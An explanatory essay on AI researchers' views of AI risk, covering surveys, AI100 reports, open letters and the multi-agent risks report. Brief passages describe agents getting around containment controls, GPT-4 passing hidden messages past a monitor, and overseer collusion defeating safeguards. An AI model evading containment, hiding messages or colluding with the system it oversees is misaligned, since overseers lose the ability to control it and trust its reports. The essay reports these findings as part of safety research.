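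The panel also surveyed AI researchers and received 475 responses. Some of the questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities:

- 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.
- 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.
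- 70 percent opposed a halt to AGI research until people can fully control such systems.

A random sample of 475 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points on the first figure. These respondents chose to answer, so the real uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size. The word "fully" also sets a very high standard, since nobody fully controls an airliner or a hospital. A researcher who wants a halt until there is good evidence of safety could still reject the proposal, so the 70 percent covers both people who see no need for a pause and people who want a different one.

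The first figure also shows how confident researchers can be about a question they recently got wrong. According to Stanford HAI, Wooldridge's seminar on the 2026 report addressed why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. The respondents may still be right, because a method can exceed expectations and still fall short of general intelligence. But a large majority is weak evidence when its members share the same training and made the same mistake.

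### What a panel's text reveals about its chair

The AAAI panel included both Stuart Russell, who warns that the race between AI companies could end in human extinction, and Wooldridge, who doubts that extinction deserves priority. Both put their names to the same report, so quoting it does not show what either of them personally believes.

The AI100 reports raise the same difficulty. Rahwan told hpd that very busy researchers in different time zones wrote the 2026 report together. Some met at a conference in Singapore, and they made the most progress at a writing workshop that Wooldridge organized in Oxford. Many rounds of comments followed, including some from the standing committee. Everybody has to be able to accept the final wording, which may not be what any one of them would have written, and vague sentences are easier to accept. For example, Wooldridge could agree that science-fiction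 risks are emerging while thinking of the explosive toy drones he described to the Lords in 2017, and a colleague could agree while thinking of agents that escape their operators.

Such a sentence is weak evidence of what the chair believes, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader starts by putting the chance that a chair believes a certain claim at 50 percent. A chair who believes it would leave it in the report 95 percent of the time. A chair who doubts it might still leave it in 60 percent of the time, because colleagues want it and the wording is mild. Seeing the claim in print would then raise the reader's estimate only to 61 percent. If the chair had written alone, and would publish a claim he doubted only 5 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 95 percent.

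Stone's remark to Markoff is better evidence of his own opinion than anything in the 2016 report, because he chose the words and defended the decision in public. But he was explaining what a panel had done, and he made the remark ten years ago. Stanford HAI quotes him as saying that the reports are unique because AI insiders write them as part of a century-long study. Insiders know how the systems work, but they also depend on the field's reputation. Stone himself has held a senior position at Sony's AI company alongside his university post. Such ties are a reason to want outsiders on the panels, and the committee has appointed some, but they don't justify dismissing what Stone says.

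Stone wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) with Horvitz, McIlraith and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. It is a more personal source than the reports. The four wrote it as AI100's founder and leaders rather than as a study panel, so each had a much larger share in the text. They said that the next several decades might be a "turning point for humanity", comparable to the industrial revolution, and made ten recommendations on AI's short-term and long-term effects. They called for more scientific work on how large neural models behave.

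A turning point can be for the better, so this is not a prediction of catastrophe or a retraction of what Stone said about the singularity in 2016. But Stone and his coauthors differ from Wooldridge, who complains that existential risk sucks the oxygen out of the room. They put near and distant effects on one list of priorities, and the research they call for on how models behave would help with both.

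## What other leading multi-agent researchers say about AI risk

Horvitz, McIlraith and Conitzer, Stone's three coauthors on *Now, Later, and Lasting*, signed a much blunter text the year before that paper, in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Edith Elkind signed it too. Nick Jennings thinks it unhelpful to picture the future of AI as either utopia or catastrophe. The research of Sarit Kraus, Katia Sycara and Michael Luck bears directly on safety, but you can't tell from it how likely they think a catastrophe is.

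### Jennings on people and societies of agents

In September 2026, Jennings wrote in *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it’s artificial societies* that neither extreme was "particularly helpful". He is more interested in what happens when millions of agents interact. In a supply chain, the agents of a manufacturer, a supplier and a warehouse may each do what their designers intended, while the chain as a whole does not behave sensibly. He cited an experiment involving OpenAI and the technology platform Hugging Face, in which thousands of agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and got around the security controls meant to contain them. Those controls were deliberately weak, so the experiment is better evidence of what many agents can do together than of how well real defenses would hold. Jennings concluded that people should be cautious but not stop work.

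A month earlier, in *The Age of AI Societies*, Jennings (2026) had criticized the assumption that once individual systems are capable enough, the rest is "largely an engineering problem". He listed open questions, such as how agents that have never met can trust each other and how people stay appropriately involved. If a group's behavior is harder to predict than that of any one member, catastrophe is also harder to rule out. But Jennings may only mean that the two extremes crowd out more useful questions, much as Wooldridge complains, which would leave open how likely a catastrophe is.

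His earlier statements were mostly about AI's effect on jobs. In Archives of IT's *Prof Nick Jennings full interview transcript* (2020), he called himself an optimist who expected AI to automate some tasks, create new jobs and leave plenty of employment. Jennings (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to your job*, acknowledged the threat to jobs and asked people to keep questioning what AI's risks and long-term effects might be.

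Jennings's most important research for safety is on teams in which control passes between people and software. The charity Rescue Global used to work out by hand which rescue teams to send where, when and with what supplies. For the response to the 2015 Nepal earthquake, Jennings and his colleagues automated that calculation, because computers are good at searching through many combinations. But the charity's planners always wanted to change something, for reasons that were not in the data. For example, if the software sends three teams to three villages and a planner hears on the radio that the bridge to one of them is down, the planner redirects that team and the software recalculates the other two routes to fit the change.

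This works as long as the person has something to add. A radio report about a bridge improves the plan, but a hunch may make it worse. As the software gets better data, hunches will make up a larger share of the changes people want.

Jennings also likes to use AI to check human decisions. Where two doctors now read the same cancer scan, he would prefer one doctor and one machine, because they detect different things. If each misses 10 of every 100 tumors, both will miss only about one when their mistakes are unrelated, but all ten when they fail on the same faint tumors. So the machine is most useful when its mistakes differ from the doctor's, which is less likely if it learned from doctors' readings.

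Both arrangements work only if a decision can wait for a person, as a rescue plan usually can. But Jennings also imagines a customer's agent negotiating a mortgage with a bank's agent, and no staff could review millions of such deals as they happen. His disaster work shows how people can stay involved when there are few decisions and enough time, but not how they could oversee negotiations on that scale.

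### Kraus, Sycara and Luck on advice, trust and norms

Kraus was on Stone's 2016 AI100 panel, but its text is weak evidence of her opinions, as it is of his. In her research she designs agents that negotiate with people and advise them. People usually refuse an offer of 1 coin out of 100, although in theory a rational person would take it, since 1 is better than nothing. An agent designed for perfectly rational opponents therefore bargains badly with people. Kraus and her colleagues built agents that learn from records of human play how people respond to offers, and then choose the offer with the best expected result. Suppose people accept 50 coins 95 percent of the time, 40 coins 80 percent of the time and 1 coin 5 percent of the time. The agent can expect to keep 47.5 coins with the first offer, 48 with the second and about 5 with the third, so it offers 40.

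They applied the same idea to advice. A navigation system's owner may want drivers to save fuel, while the drivers want to save time. If the system keeps sending them on slow routes, they will stop following it, so even a system designed only to save fuel does better if it gives some weight to their time. But this only holds if the drivers notice the delay. Someone who asks an agent about a pension may not discover for years that the advice was bad. In that case, a good model of what people will accept can be used to manipulate them.

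Sycara studies when people trust robots too much or too little. If checking a robot's decision costs $5 and missing a mistake costs $100, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. A supervisor who believes the robot errs 2 percent of the time, when the true rate is 10 percent, will skip the checks and lose an average of $10 per decision instead of $5. Another who believes the rate is 10 percent, when it is really 1 percent, will check everything, spending $5 per decision to avoid an expected loss of $1. Encouraging people to trust robots more would help the overcautious supervisor but harm the careless one, and both need better information about the robot.

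That information is hard to get when there are many robots. Sycara and her colleagues studied people who steered a simulated swarm on a search mission. They judged the swarm by how it looked, because they could not easily see how well it was searching. An operator could therefore keep trusting a swarm that holds a neat formation but misses half the area.

Luck thinks research on norms could help regulate AI. With Fabiola López y López and Mark d'Inverno, he developed a framework in which a norm specifies who must obey it, what they must do or avoid, when it applies, which exceptions it allows, and what reward or punishment follows. For example, a trade association might forbid grocers' agents to spend more than £500 a day without the owner's approval, except to replace spoiled stock, and suspend any agent that breaks this rule.

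An agent that reasons about norms can weigh the punishment against the benefit and decide to break a rule, which it cannot do with a limit built into the payment system. This flexibility is useful when a rule fits a situation badly, but it also means that norms restrain only those with something to lose, so the threat of suspension does not deter a fraudster who keeps setting up new agents.

The doctoral center that Luck directed at King's College London concentrated on symbolic AI, in which designers write out knowledge and rules so that people can check them. The center defined safe systems as those that come with some assurance that they behave correctly, and trusted systems as those in which ordinary users can have well-placed confidence. Nobody can yet read a language model's rules this way, so these methods are easier to apply to the limits engineers program around a model than to the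 model itself.

### Elkind and the two open letters

According to the statement Elkind signed, reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The Center for AI Safety kept it short to make it easier for experts who worry about the most severe risks to say so. Conitzer and the University of Michigan's Michael Wellman, who have both won the Autonomous Agents Research Award, also signed. So did Nisarg Shah of Toronto, and Karl Tuyls and Joel Leibo, both then at Google DeepMind.

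A signature is better evidence of a personal view than a committee's report, because signing was voluntary. But it does not show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in 1,000 could still sign because the loss would be so large. The statement also does not specify what governments or companies should do.

Conitzer also signed a more specific demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. They raised present harms such as propaganda and lost jobs alongside "loss of control of our civilization".

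The leading labs did not pause, which is how firms in a prisoner's dilemma would respond to a request with no penalty for refusing. The signatories' fallback was a government-imposed moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, and only that part of their plan could have changed the firms' incentives.

Elkind and Conitzer have also worked together on how a group with conflicting preferences can choose fairly. In 2015, with Toby Walsh and three others, they defined a standard called justified representation for elections with several winners. Suppose 100 people must choose five rules for an AI system they will all use. Sixty approve one set of five rules, and the other forty approve a completely different set. If the five most popular rules win, the forty get none of the rules they approve. Justified representation uses the number of voters per winner, which here is 100 divided by 5, or 20.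 Whenever at least 20 people all approve the same rule, the winning rules must include one that at least one of them approves. The forty therefore get at least one of their rules, and under a stronger version of the standard they get two.

One voting method that meets both versions counts a voter's first winning rule as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓, and so on. Five rules from the majority's list then score 137 in total, while three from the majority's list and two from the minority's score 170, the highest possible.

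AI companies face the same problem when they train a model on the preferences of many people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the most standard way of combining those preferences corresponds to a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. The option with the most points wins, so the same minority can lose repeatedly. A fairer rule would help decide what an AI system should do, but would not ensure that the system does it.

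### Safe agents that fail together

Wellman was a major contributor to the report by Hammond and colleagues, and Conitzer was an adviser. The report has 44 authors, and they did not all have to endorse every claim, so it is weaker evidence of either man's opinion than his signature on the extinction statement.

Most safety research deals with one AI system at a time. Hammond and colleagues' central argument is that agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even when each is capable and aligned, meaning that it acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for. They distinguish three ways this happens. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete.

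They tested miscoordination with two language models that controlled simulated cars. They trained one on American rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. With it, they failed in 31 of 40. The training made each model better at driving in its own country but left the pair with conflicting rules. The models were old and the mixture of rules was artificial, so the failure rates would not carry over to real roads, but conflicting rules can cause this kind of failure without either condition.

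AI assistants can cause conflict simply by obeying their users. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. If many assistants do this, diners can't find tables while restaurants sit half empty, even though each assistant has served its user well.

Hammond and colleagues cite German gas stations as an example of collusion. Many stations adopted pricing algorithms starting in 2017, which raised profit margins by 9 percent where a station had competitors and by 28 percent where it had exactly one. The algorithms did not need to communicate. A station benefits from cutting its price if it wins customers before its rival reacts. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the station gains almost nothing, and its own software can learn to stop cutting.

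Collusion is also a problem for AI safety, because several proposed safeguards use one AI system to oversee another. If the overseer and the system it watches learn to cooperate, the safeguard fails. In one experiment the report describes, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 percent of the time while an equally capable overseer monitored it.

Little of this is about extinction, and someone who rejects the extinction statement can accept nearly all of the report by Hammond and colleagues. They chose concrete examples "at a more modest scale" over stories of catastrophe, though they mention an eventual loss of control as one result of failures that spread between connected systems.

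### Whether ordinary testing and regulation are enough

A skeptic could also accept the examples but deny that they call for anything new. Traffic law already makes everyone in a country pull over to the same side. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, competition authorities pursue cartels, and courts hold careless companies liable. Hammond and colleagues concede part of this. They expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, and they want regulators to learn from financial markets. Their publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, also acknowledges in *New Report* that most of the dynamics they describe have not yet emerged.

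They reply that developers test AI systems in isolation. If 30 companies each sell one agent, there are 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three, and every update to one agent means retesting 29 pairs. Rival companies would also have to test unreleased products together, which commercial secrecy discourages. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange such tests, for example through their AI safety institutes.

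Even thorough tests of small groups of AI agents could miss failures that appear only in large ones. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov develop scenarios of such failures in electricity grids and social welfare. A simple case is a home battery whose agent starts charging when electricity becomes cheap. Ten such batteries are harmless, but if 100,000 start in the same minute, each drawing 5 kilowatts, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station. In August 2026, researchers from City St George's, University of London and two other universities argued by analogy with human settlements that groups of AI agents develop new rules and problems as they grow.

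The law has gaps as well. Authorities may struggle to show that two pricing algorithms intended to collude, and existing statutes may not cover what they did. Liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent could reasonably have expected the harm, both may escape liability.

The skeptic's strongest point is that many problems are simple to fix once someone has noticed them. A random delay of a few minutes in each battery would spread out the surge, and a regulator could require one without any new theory of agents. But regulators often notice a problem only after it has done damage. American stock markets, for example, adopted market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash. The peace research institute SIPRI wants governments to respond to the risks of interacting agents while such agents are still new. Waiting for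 the first failure is reasonable only if people can recover from it, and those who signed the extinction statement don't assume they can.
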